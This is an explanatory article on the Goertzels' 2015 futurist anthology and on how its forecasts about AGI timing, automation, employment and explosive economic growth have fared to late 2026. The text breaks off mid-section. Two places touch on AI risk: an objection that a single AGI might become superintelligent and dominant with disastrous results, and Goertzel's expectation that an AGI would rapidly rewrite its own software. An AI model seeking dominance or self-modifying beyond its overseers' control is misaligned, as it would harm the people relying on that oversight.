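# The End of the Beginning (2015): the Goertzels' book of forecasts for a society near the Singularity

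## How the book was made and what it set out to forecast, 2012 to 2015

*The End of the Beginning* (2015), subtitled *Life, Society and Economy on the Brink of the Singularity*, is a collection of 21 chapters about how people might live and work in the years before machines overtake human intelligence. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel edited it with his father, the sociologist Ted Goertzel, and Humanity+ Press published it. Eighteen authors contributed chapters on subjects including unemployment, longevity, surveillance, digital money and war.

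Ben Goertzel took a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University and taught at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand before moving into software. By 2015 he was chief scientist of Aidyia Holdings, a financial prediction firm, and chairman of several other ventures, including the foundation behind OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks a person can, including unfamiliar ones. The Online Books Page's *Ben Goertzel* credits him with helping to popularise the term. His father, Ted Goertzel, taught at Rutgers University and worked on political sociology, statistics and the psychology of public figures. Hachette Book Group's *Ted Goertzel* lists *Turncoats and True Believers* among his books. The two had already written a biography of the chemist Linus Pauling, and they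 taught a joint course on "Singularity Studies" at Rutgers.

The press of Humanity+ published the book. Humanity+ began in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association, and it promotes transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Ben Goertzel chaired the organisation when he and his father were looking for chapters, and he was its vice chairman when the book came out. Its press also published at least four of his other books between 2010 and 2016.

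### The Singularity as Vinge and Kurzweil had described it

The Singularity is a predicted time when machines become much more intelligent than people and change society in ways no one can reliably forecast. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The usual argument for expecting the Singularity is that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, which would do the same, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion".

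Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known early statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored that March. "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," Vinge wrote, predicting that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic and reached far more readers, above all with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil, AI will pass human level by the end of the 2020s and become superintelligent, meaning far above human level in nearly every field, during the 2030s. In that forecast, people will connect their brains directly to AI by 2045, a merger that Kurzweil calls the Singularity.

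Vinge and Kurzweil both looked mainly at the destination. The Goertzels wanted a book about the road.

### The call for chapters

In the winter of 2012–13, Goertzel and Goertzel were soliciting chapter proposals for the book. Their *Call for Book Chapters* set a deadline of 15 February 2013 for abstracts of 300 to 800 words. They wrote that nobody knew when the Singularity would come, "or even if", and they thought it likely that the elements of AGI would appear "gradually and unevenly over a period of years" rather than in one dramatic event. If so, people would spend decades living with partial versions of these technologies, knowing that much stronger ones might follow. The editors thought that working out what those decades might be like would help connect the outlook of techno-futurists with that of the people who set social and economic policy.

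The Goertzels told prospective contributors that they were "not centrally interested" in the effects of extremely mature and powerful technology. They wanted to know how society and the economy might gradually change as computers got smarter, nanotechnology became more flexible and links between brains and computers spread. Most of their suggested questions were about distribution and power: whether advanced technology would go to the few or the many, who would support the unemployed if automation caused mass unemployment, and whether governments would use surveillance to watch everyone or ordinary people would watch the powerful and each other (sousveillance). They also asked about life-extension pills, blissful drugs, the future of religion, and the violent struggle over intelligent machines predicted by Hugo de Garis, who later contributed to the book. They argued that these questions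 were worth examining even if the Singularity hypothesis proved false, because some of the radical technologies would very probably arrive anyway.

In the call, Goertzel and Goertzel also warned that existing theories "cannot be considered reliable guides". Sociologists and economists had built them by studying the past, and the future would be very different if the hypothesis was even roughly correct. The theories might still supply insight and inspiration. The editors asked for "practical extrapolation" instead of precise analysis, which was not yet possible.

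These two instructions are in tension. Anyone who extrapolates assumes that some past regularity will continue, and if the regularities that economists study are suspect, trends in computing or in the spread of networks need defending too. The contributors did extrapolate. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, for example, says in his preprint's abstract that he extends present trends, technologies and evolutionary mechanisms. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) were more cautious in *A World of Views*, writing that the process now under way would "most probably not yield the scenarios that we project". They then offered their own vision, which they considered both realistic and desirable.

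The editors planned a popular book with some academic discipline. Chapters were to run from 3,000 to 6,000 words and the whole volume from 60,000 to 80,000. The editors wanted chapters for general readers who could follow *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal* but had no special knowledge of economics, sociology or technology. An accepted abstract did not guarantee a place in the book, and the editors promised peer review of every submission. That promise deserves some credit, but review within a circle of like-minded authors is more likely to catch poor arguments than a premise that everyone in the circle shares.

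### From drafts to publication

Several chapters existed well before the book was published. Clément Vidal, a philosopher in Brussels, gave a seminar there on 28 June 2013 under the title he later used for his chapter, according to the invitation, *Distributing Cognition* (Vidal 2013). David Weinbaum, another contributor, coordinated the seminar series. Heylighen had a preprint out the same year, and Viktoras Veitas and Weinbaum released theirs in October 2014. The references for Heylighen's talk *The Global Brain* date his chapter 2014, so he apparently expected the book sooner. Aubrey de Grey's chapter may have even older roots, since Fight Aging!'s *The Methuselarity* cites a paper he published in 2009 under the same title. The delay matters for judging the forecasts, because an author who wrote "in the next few decades" in 2013 was counting from two years before the date on the cover.

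The book appeared on 9 July 2015. The organisers of AGI-15, that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, had planned a panel around it. AGI-15's *Workshop on Socioeconomic Implications* (2015) lists the panellists as both Goertzels, Veitas, Weinbaum and Hruy Tsegaye of iCog Labs in Addis Ababa. Ted Goertzel gave the workshop's keynote, on predicting the future of posthuman intelligence. In late August, Heylighen (2015) sent colleagues the table of contents and a link to a free PDF in *Book "The End of the Beginning" finally published!*. The book is almost certainly longer than the planned 80,000 words, which would average fewer than 110 words a page over the Kindle edition's 739 pages.

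The chapters also went beyond the editors' brief in scope. The editors had asked for gradual effects, but the abstract of *Distributing Cognition* (2015), Vidal's chapter, introduces a fictional day in 2060 and ends by suggesting that "global brains" elsewhere in the universe may already have solved their energy problems.

### Who wrote it

The table sorts the chapters by broad subject. Three chapters deal only with the global brain, the idea that people and machines linked by the Internet form one distributed intelligence.

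| Subject | Chapters and authors |
|---|---|
| When machines will match people | 1, Ted Goertzel and Ben Goertzel |
| Growth, jobs, money and economic systems | 2, Robin Hanson; 7, Wayne Radinsky; 15, Chris Odom; 16, Ben Goertzel; 19, Ted Goertzel |
| Robots and moral responsibility | 6, Daryl Nazareth; 8, David Burke |
| Longer lives and altered bodies | 3, Max More; 4, John Hewitt; 5, Aubrey de Grey |
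| The global brain | 10, Francis Heylighen; 11, Clément Vidal; 12, Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum |
| War and surveillance | 9, Hugo de Garis; 17, Ben Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj |
| China and Africa | 13, Mingyu Huang; 14, Hruy Tsegaye |
| Human nature and the world after the Singularity | 18 and 20, Ben Goertzel; 21, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel |

The editors wrote or co-wrote seven of the 21 chapters, including the first and the last six. Most of the other contributors came from Ben Goertzel's existing circles. De Grey is a well-known campaigner for medical treatment of ageing, and More is a founder of modern transhumanism. The four people who wrote the global-brain chapters all belonged to the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, which Heylighen has directed since its founding in 2012, according to PESA Agora. In an introduction to an interview with Heylighen for IEET, a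 technology-ethics institute, Ben Goertzel recalled prompting him to hold a workshop on the global brain in the summer of 2001. Hanson had a more conventional academic post. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* describes him as an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, with a doctorate in social science and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he specialised in a future run by simulated brains.

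This was by design, since the call had invited "leading, and up-and-coming futurist thinkers". The book is therefore good evidence of what informed enthusiasts expected in the mid-2010s, but poor evidence of what experts in general believed. A survey of AI researchers or labour economists in 2013 would have included people who thought the whole subject misconceived and so would not have sent abstracts to a volume about life on the brink of the Singularity. When several contributors agree that radical change is coming within decades, their agreement mostly reflects who answered the invitation.

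The AI researcher Toby Walsh offered an outside view in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), published some months after the book. Walsh thought machines might well reach superhuman intelligence eventually, but perhaps only because we had programmed much of it "painfully ourselves", without runaway self-improvement. The effect on the economy and society could then be smaller than either optimists or pessimists predicted. Walsh still expected AI to have a large impact on work and war, and urged planning for it at once. The Goertzels had made a similar point about the value of their questions if the hypothesis failed.

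The contributors' views differed. Veitas and Weinbaum wrote that "we do not know whether a Singularity will ever happen", and they preferred to speak of a process, already 2.5 million years old, in which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology. The book also contains some criticism of its own chapters. In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), fourteen pages printed at the end of Vidal's chapter, one participant praises a paper for making a benevolent global brain plausible but objects that nothing in it shows this outcome to be particularly likely, since a single AGI system might become superintelligent and dominant first, with disastrous results. The objection applies to much futurist writing, because a scenario can be coherent at every step and still be only one of many coherent scenarios.

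### Reception

Goertzel's *The End of the Beginning* (2015) seems to have drawn no review in the press or in a scholarly journal. More than a year before the book was published, HuffPost's *The Road to Superintelligence* (2014) summarised one of its chapters, Heylighen's paper, and called it one of the best descriptions of a potential future world. On Goodreads, 36 people have rated the book, and 25 of them gave it four or five stars. One reader in January 2016 called it "a long slog through a bunch of futurist fantasies"; another, five years later, found it heavy going in places but worth the effort. Nobody appears to have checked the book's forecasts in print.

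### How to judge the forecasts

The book's forecasts need sorting before anyone can check them, because the chapters mix several kinds of statement. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had the same difficulty with AI predictions generally. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, they proposed a scheme for classifying predictions and tools for judging them, and tried the tools on five famous cases, from the Dartmouth conference that launched the field to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

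A simpler rule is enough for a single book. A forecast can be checked if it states an outcome and a date clearly enough for someone to judge it right or wrong. It held if the outcome happened by that date and failed if it did not. A forecast dated after December 2026 is not yet due, and one without a clear outcome or a clear date is too vague to judge. Some authors attach a condition, such as enough funding for a particular project, and those forecasts can be judged only if the condition is met.

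Vinge's 1993 sentence illustrates the rule. It has a deadline, March 2023, and an outcome, the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. No machine surpassed people across the full range of intellectual work by that month, so on the natural reading the forecast failed. A defender could reply that Vinge predicted only the means, and that the chips of 2023 were already powerful enough. The wording allows that reply, but the dispute is still about a definite claim.

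Vidal's day in 2060 is a scenario rather than a forecast, even though it has a date. It illustrates what life might be like if people hand over more and more mental functions to machines. Vidal does not claim that the details will come true, so if 2060 turns out otherwise he will not have been wrong in the way that Vinge was. Heylighen (2013), in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, makes a proposal, a "global immune system" to guard against the dangers of a highly connected world. It is fair to ask whether anyone has built one and whether it would work. The same abstract also contains a forecast, that the global brain will probably acquire practical versions of omniscience and omnipotence "within the next few decades". This forecast is vague. Heylighen defines omnipotence as the ability to provide any product or service at negligible cost, but he gives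 no price below which a cost is negligible and no year by which the forecast should have come true.

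## When human-level AI would arrive: the Goertzels' forecasts from 2009 to 2026

Before they wrote the book's opening chapter, "Predicting the Age of Post-Human Intelligences", the Goertzels had asked other researchers when AGI would arrive. With the risk researcher Seth Baum, they surveyed 21 people who attended the AGI-09 conference in Washington, DC, in March 2009. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) presented the highlights in a magazine, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the results in a forecasting journal. In the same years, Ben Goertzel was giving talks in which he forecast much earlier dates than his respondents did.

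### The survey of AGI-09 attendees

The respondents estimated when AI would reach four milestones: conversing well enough to pass for a human (the Turing test), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science of Nobel quality, and surpassing human intelligence. For each milestone they gave a best guess and dates at 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent confidence. They also gave estimates assuming that AGI research received an extra $100 billion a year, although because of a typing error some of them were given a figure of $1 billion.

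According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, an even chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Nobody can judge these forecasts yet, because a 10 per cent chance isn't proved wrong when the event doesn't happen, and 2040 is still well ahead. People also disagree about what the test requires. When respondents asked, the surveyors told them to imagine an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one by trickery.

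All agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the others. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, since a machine taking the test would have to hide that it was smarter than a human. Another pointed out that AI might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a third grader.

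Of the 21 respondents, eleven worked or studied in universities, six of them as doctoral students, and 17 were doing AI research. AI Impacts warns that attendees of an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about its timing. An earlier poll shows how much the choice of respondents matters. At AI@50, a 2006 conference, pollsters asked academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent answered "never".

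Goertzel and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their own results broadly agreed with this poll. That is hard to reconcile with the figures, since at most 18 per cent of the AI@50 group expected success within 50 years, whereas most of the AGI-09 group expected it within decades. James Barrat and Ben Goertzel later surveyed attendees of AGI-11, and nearly half of the 60 who replied expected AGI before 2030, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*. The AGI-09 and AGI-11 surveys drew on the same community, so the second adds little independent support to the first.

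The answers about money are relevant to Ben Goertzel's own forecasts. Respondents moved their dates by only a few years when they imagined the extra funding. Several feared that it would slow the field by turning researchers into administrators, and many thought AGI depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Goertzel and colleagues judged these views sincere, because the respondents would have been the first to gain from more funding. A strong majority favoured designs that combined many approaches. No single approach on the list, which included neural networks, had strong support from more than a few people.

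### Ben Goertzel's own dates

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". Three years later he told the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the subject, that seven years remained. The New Atlantis (2009) reported his caveat that the ten years had applied only if people really tried. At the end of 2014, when about two years remained by his 2009 count, Goertzel collected essays from 2008 to 2011 in a book called *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*.

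The ten years ended in 2016 without AGI. At a summit in Panama City in March 2024, Goertzel said AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030, but could possibly arrive in 2027. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* also reports that he conceded he "could be wrong" and that AGI might need an enormous quantum computer. *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (Goertzel, January 2026) called AGI's arrival that year "possible, not probable" and gave 2027 or 2028 as his best guess.

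Ben Goertzel gave a slightly later date to the podcaster Liron Shapira in a debate that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. The debate is probably from 2026, since Goertzel mentions the model GPT-5.5 in it. He agreed that 2029 was still a good estimate and allowed for 2027 or 2032.

| When he spoke | Date for AGI or the Singularity | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
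| 2006 | 2016, if people really tried | 10 | The New Atlantis |
| 2009 | 2016, on the same condition | 7 | The New Atlantis |
| March 2024 | 2029 or 2030; possibly 2027 | 5 to 6 | Live Science |
| January 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 1 to 2 | Goertzel |
| Probably 2026 | 2029; possibly 2027 or 2032 | about 3 | Shapira |

The two most recent dates differ by a year or two, which is small compared with his uncertainty about them. Both fall within the "three to eight years" he gave in Panama.

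Shapira recalled that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, once expected AGI around 2050 and brought their estimate forward by about a decade at a time as new versions of ChatGPT came out. By the time of the debate, they had converged on a date close to 2029. Shapira had also been "more of a 2050 type of person" until a few years earlier. The shift of some twenty years on Metaculus towards Goertzel's forecast is a point in his favour, but it doesn't show that his forecast is correct.

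### Whether the dates recede

An old complaint is that AI forecasts always put human-level AI about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

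Armstrong and Sotala also checked a more mocking theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Most of the 95 predicted dates had not yet arrived, so the study does not prove that experts predict AI no more accurately than anyone else, although people sometimes cite it that way. Armstrong and Sotala compared how far ahead people looked, and they granted that experts might still turn out to be more accurate. Their better argument against the experts was that expert predictions often differed by fifty years. They also cited psychological research showing that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, feedback that someone forecasting the first AGI does not get.

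None of the dates in the table was 16 to 25 years away when it was forecast. Between 2006 and 2024, Goertzel's date moved from 2016 to about 2029, a delay of roughly thirteen years over eighteen. It also went from ten years away to five or six. If he had always said "ten years", his date would have reached 2034 by 2024. Since then, it has stayed the same or moved slightly earlier. He may still be too early, as he was in 2006. In January he guessed that human-level AI would arrive by the end of 2028.

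Kurzweil's date falls within the suspect range. In 2005 he forecast human-level AI by 2029, 24 years ahead, and he has kept to that date. If AGI arrives by then, his forecast will have been right despite fitting the suspicious pattern. Goertzel told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 at the time and disagreed only about how fast things would move afterwards. If he remembers correctly, he thought in those years that AGI would probably come around 2029 but that with enough effort it could come by about 2016, the date he promoted in the titles of his talks.

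### Whether "if we really try" can fail

Goertzel's ten-year forecast depended on how hard people tried. When Shapira suggested that he had been a decade early, Goertzel answered that the human species "certainly didn't" try hard enough. Shapira accepted this and agreed that more effort could have brought AGI a few years closer.

Armstrong and Sotala count conditional predictions as valid, because a prediction is anything that narrows what people should expect. Goertzel's forecast rules out a world in which people try hard for ten years and still have no AGI. Testing it requires a date for when the trying began. Goertzel came close to giving one in the debate, where he said that those who controlled the resources began to try in earnest only after ChatGPT shocked them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ten years of trying would end in late 2032, at the far end of his current range.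 If AGI has not arrived by then, the forecast will have failed by his own account of when serious effort began, though he could still reply that the money went to the wrong designs.

If respondents to the AGI-09 survey were right that $100 billion a year would bring AGI only a few years sooner, a great effort from 2006 would not have produced it by 2016, and the forecast would have been wrong even with its condition met. Events since 2022 give Goertzel some support, because progress has been fast while companies have spent heavily. But it is hard to tell whether the spending caused the progress, since Goertzel himself told Shapira that investors put large sums into a technology only after it has proved its worth in practice.

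Shapira also asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would try just hard enough to reach AGI in 2029. Goertzel replied that Kurzweil's curves already reflected how willing people are to back a new technology. This is a reasonable defence of Kurzweil, but it weakens Goertzel's own slogan, "Ten years if we really try". If past behaviour predicts future effort, Goertzel had little reason to expect the extraordinary effort that his condition required, and the slogan reads more like an appeal than a forecast. The New Atlantis reported that he ended his 2009 talk by asking for money and C++ programmers.

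### The route: OpenCog, Hyperon and neural networks

Goertzel could be right about when AGI will arrive even if he is wrong about how it will be built. He expected it to come from systems that combine several kinds of AI, as OpenCog was meant to do. At the 2009 summit he distinguished several kinds of memory, including those for skills, events and facts. He wanted to put them into one store of knowledge, where the parts of the system would help one another, an effect he called "cognitive synergy".

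The reporter from The New Atlantis was unimpressed. Goertzel had spent much of his time on the ambiguity of ordinary language. The reporter considered this a beginner's problem, which the field had worked on without success since its early days. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, have since overcome much of that problem without using anything like OpenCog's design.

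Goertzel's current project, OpenCog Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, in which a program varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. LLMs are one of several components. IFLScience quotes him as saying that Hyperon should give LLMs deeper creativity and better multi-stage reasoning. He hopes that a system will eventually be able to write improved versions of itself.

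Goertzel argues for Hyperon mainly by pointing to what LLMs lack. He told Shapira that they are bad at tying their reasoning to observed reality, poor at several kinds of memory and mostly derivative in what they create. He gives most weight to how they learn. Developers train a model and then freeze its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, because further training can erase earlier knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A human brain keeps learning while it works. Companies now attach external memory to their models, which Goertzel thinks makes commercial sense but will not lead to AGI.

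Ben Goertzel is less hostile to LLMs than critics such as the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who think LLMs lead away from AGI. People at the other extreme expect larger LLMs with a few additions to reach AGI. Goertzel would keep the LLM as a "knowledge oracle" that a different central system consults.

Goertzel can point to some evidence that builders of commercial systems are moving towards his approach. Programs for mathematics pair an LLM with a formal verifier, which checks each step of a proof. Leaked code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed about 600,000 lines of conventional software around the model, which he described to Shapira as "neural-symbolic hackery". But the LLM still does most of the reasoning in these products, while other software handles checking and memory, which is close to the reverse of Hyperon's plan. Most of the progress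 so far has come from companies that put the LLM at the centre.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished goals that take only "grind", meaning a lot of money and work, from goals that need an insight nobody has had yet. Growth in computer power can be used to date AGI only if grind is enough, which is a weak point in Goertzel's case. He answers that the necessary ideas already exist in older AI research and only need to be fitted together. Yet in the same debate he said that only better fundamental learning algorithms would overcome catastrophic forgetting. If those algorithms still have to be discovered, hardware trends can't be used to predict when that will happen.

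Armstrong and Sotala cite research showing that people estimate the length of projects quite well unless they are directly involved. Goertzel is directly involved in building AGI, and he told Shapira that he expected to reach it before the large companies and the Chinese government. In Panama he offered Hyperon as one of three lines of evidence for his dates, alongside Kurzweil's curves and the recent improvement in LLMs. Outsiders can inspect the curves and use the LLMs, but they have much less evidence for judging how close Hyperon is.

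Goertzel also expects events to speed up once AGI exists, though Toby Walsh doubted this. Goertzel told Shapira that a human-level system could make itself ten to a hundred times more efficient by rewriting its software alone, and he expected a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months. He thought it would take that long only because the machine might be cautious about altering its own mind. His argument is a good reason to think today's software could be much improved, but a weaker reason to think a machine no cleverer than its designers would find most of that improvement within a year.

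### "Gradually and unevenly"

In their call for chapters, the Goertzels had also forecast that AGI would arrive gradually and unevenly. Progress up to 2026 fits that forecast, most clearly in mathematics. In 2025, AI systems mastered the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In January 2026, Goertzel expected them to contribute to long-unsolved problems within the year, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a million-dollar prize.

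Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven prize problems, as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could foresee. Goertzel named no particular problem and predicted only possible "progress" on the prize problems, so almost any partial result would fit his forecast.

The unevenness is just as clear. Goertzel described to Shapira systems that write essays, do mathematics and work out new theories in physics, yet lack some common sense and self-understanding. He said nobody had foreseen the order in which machines would acquire human abilities. The editors had not tried to predict it, and "unevenly" would have fitted almost any order. Some AGI-09 respondents were more specific. One argued that powerful, creative thinking would probably be easier to build than an imitation of a human mind with all its boredom and distractions.

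Goertzel no longer seems to expect the last step to be gradual. In January 2026 he wrote of a "genuine breakthrough" to AGI that would make every other item on his list minor by comparison. This is much closer to the single dramatic event that he and his father thought unlikely in their call. The two views are compatible if years of patchy progress end in a sudden jump, but none had come by early December 2026.

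## Work, growth and money: the forecasts of 2015 and the record to 2026

The publisher's blurb lists "automation and escalating unemployment" among the book's subjects, and the title of Wayne Radinsky's chapter includes the phrase "Luddite fallacy". Economists use this phrase for the belief that labour-saving technology causes lasting mass unemployment, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. They consider it a fallacy because most people still have work after two centuries of new machines.

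### Why automation has created jobs

During the 19th century, machines replaced 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile jobs quadrupled. Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong*, which takes the example from the economist James Bessen, explains that cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. They must have bought about 200 times as much, since each yard took a fiftieth of the old labour and four times as many people were making it. Cash machines similarly reduced the number of tellers each bank branch needed. Branches then cost less to run, and banks opened enough new ones to employ more tellers in total.

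Both examples depend on demand. If people had wanted only ten times as much cloth, four-fifths of the weaving jobs would have disappeared. Displaced weavers could still have found other work, because cheap cloth leaves buyers with more money for other things. But that would have required people to remain better or cheaper than machines at making some of those things.

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the book's second chapter, described in 2008 how that condition might fail. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he pictured all tasks as a landscape beside a rising sea. Tasks that people do best, such as gourmet cooking, are on high ground, and those that machines do best are under water. As machines improve, the sea floods more tasks and some people lose work. But cheap machine work also raises the value of the human tasks that go with it. For example, mass-produced cars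 cut the pay of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and car designers.

So far the gains have outweighed the losses. Hanson thought this could change if machines became almost good enough at a vast range of jobs, because a small further improvement would then let them take over all of those jobs. Wages might still rise for the few tasks left to humans, such as serving rich people who want a human waiter, but if machines took over every task, most people could not live on what they earned.

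Hanson did not think the plateau was close. In his Overcoming Bias post *On Economic Singularity*, he answered the writer Calum Chace, who expected automation to break the old pattern. Hanson replied that people could have said for centuries that machines were approaching the ability to do every job, "and so we may still have centuries to go". He added that exponential progress in technology is compatible with a fairly constant rate of job losses. That is a good reason not to predict unemployment from chip speeds, but it is little help in judging how much work machines can already do, which has to be measured by testing them on that work.

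### What AI can do, and what has happened to employment

Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) tried to do this in *Remote Labor Index*. They gave AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

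A sixteenfold rise in little more than a year is the kind of movement Hanson's plateau would produce. But the index covers only work that someone can hand over as a self-contained project. Many jobs partly involve finding out what the customer wants, or taking responsibility when things go wrong. The best agent still fell short of the professional on almost three projects in five, so a client would need to check its work carefully or risk paying to have it redone.

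Employment has changed much less. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of American 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. This gap is relative and does not mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. Some may never have been hired, and part of the gap could come from growth in other occupations.

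In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Firms can hire fewer people without dismissing anyone, which hurts newcomers to the job market.

The Canadian results make it harder to blame AI for the fall in youth hiring. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown would have that effect, and interest rates were rising rapidly when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But a weak economy does not easily explain why the most exposed occupations did worse in France and the United States, unless those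 occupations were also the most sensitive to it.

Anyone who forecast mass unemployment by 2026 was wrong, but we can't tell from these studies whether the Luddite fallacy is still a fallacy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their results three months before an agent reached 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, and employers take time to reorganise work around a new tool. Young workers may be the first affected by a much larger change, or they may be having a few bad years of the kind earlier cohorts recovered from.

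### Hanson's economy of copied brains

Hanson's chapter is "A Tale of Two Transitions", but he made his best-known forecast about growth in other works, including the article for IEEE Spectrum. That article divides economic history into eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate, separated by short, sharp accelerations.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings so far |
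|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 |

Hanson used population as a stand-in for output in the first era. He argued that if a third transition resembled the last two, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and the world economy "would soon double in somewhere from a week to a month".

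His arithmetic doesn't quite work. Fifteen years is about 783 weeks. Dividing by 60 gives 13 weeks, and dividing by 250 gives just over three. To double in a month, the economy would have to speed up 180-fold, and to double in a week, almost 800-fold, far more than in either earlier transition. Even at the corrected rates, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year if it doubled every 13 weeks, and about 100,000-fold if it doubled every three. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* gives a doubling time of "every few weeks", which fits his historical figures better.

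The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson noted that industry had already doubled more often than foraging or farming did, which would make the next transition overdue. He also counted 16 doublings in a much earlier era of brain growth and, by analogy, suggested a transition around 2075. But the six remaining doublings, at 15 years each from 2008, would take until about 2098. Only two transitions can be measured reasonably well, so there is little evidence for any of these patterns. Hanson wrote that "we would be fools if we confidently expected all patterns to continue", but he also thought it foolish to ignore them.

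Hanson's economic mechanism is more persuasive than the pattern. He expected the first human-level machines to be brain emulations, or ems, which are computer simulations of particular human brains that can do those people's work. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to see the type and position of every part of every neuron, model how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the model on a computer. The first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand or less. An employer could train one em intensively and then copy it as often as needed.

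Hanson's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), which appeared a month before the Goertzels' book, explains why copying would matter so much. Factories can turn out machines quickly, but skilled workers take decades to raise and train, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less to output. In a standard textbook formula, output is Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent on labour matches the two-thirds of income that rich countries pay in wages. Doubling the machines alone raises output by 26 per cent, while doubling machines and workers together doubles it. If factories can make workers too, the economy can grow as fast as the factories can reproduce themselves.

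Hanson concluded that such an economy might double in a month, a week or even less. The formula shows only that the labour shortage would end. The speed of growth would then depend on how quickly builders could put up chip plants and power stations, and on whether ems could do the physical work involved. Hanson thought land and raw materials would not run short until later. Econlib (2016) rejected the prospect of growth this fast, whatever happens with AI.

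Nothing like this has begun. World output grew by roughly 3 per cent a year in the mid-2020s. At that rate it doubles in about 23 years, which is slower than in the industrial era as Hanson describes it. This slow growth doesn't refute him, because his forecast depends on machines that can do most important mental work as well as people, and he expected ems to take most jobs only "within perhaps a century".

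Hanson does seem to have been wrong about how advanced machine intelligence would arrive. In 2008 he guessed that the best chance of achieving it within a century was to copy the brain rather than try to understand the mind. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI has advanced rapidly without it. But his argument about growth doesn't depend on emulation. Companies can copy a trained language model as easily as he imagined copying an emulated brain, and he wrote that any "computer-like machines" with the necessary abilities would be enough. If AI agents come to do nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index and economic growth stays near 3 per cent for years afterwards, his argument will be hard to defend.

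### Trading in loops instead of money

Hanson's ems would still earn wages and pay rent. Ben Goertzel's chapter, "Beyond Money", instead describes an economy built on what he calls offer networks, in which software directly matches what people offer with what they want, without money. Heylighen explains in *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* how this would avoid the usual problem with barter, that two people can trade only if each wants what the other has.

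Suppose three people join:

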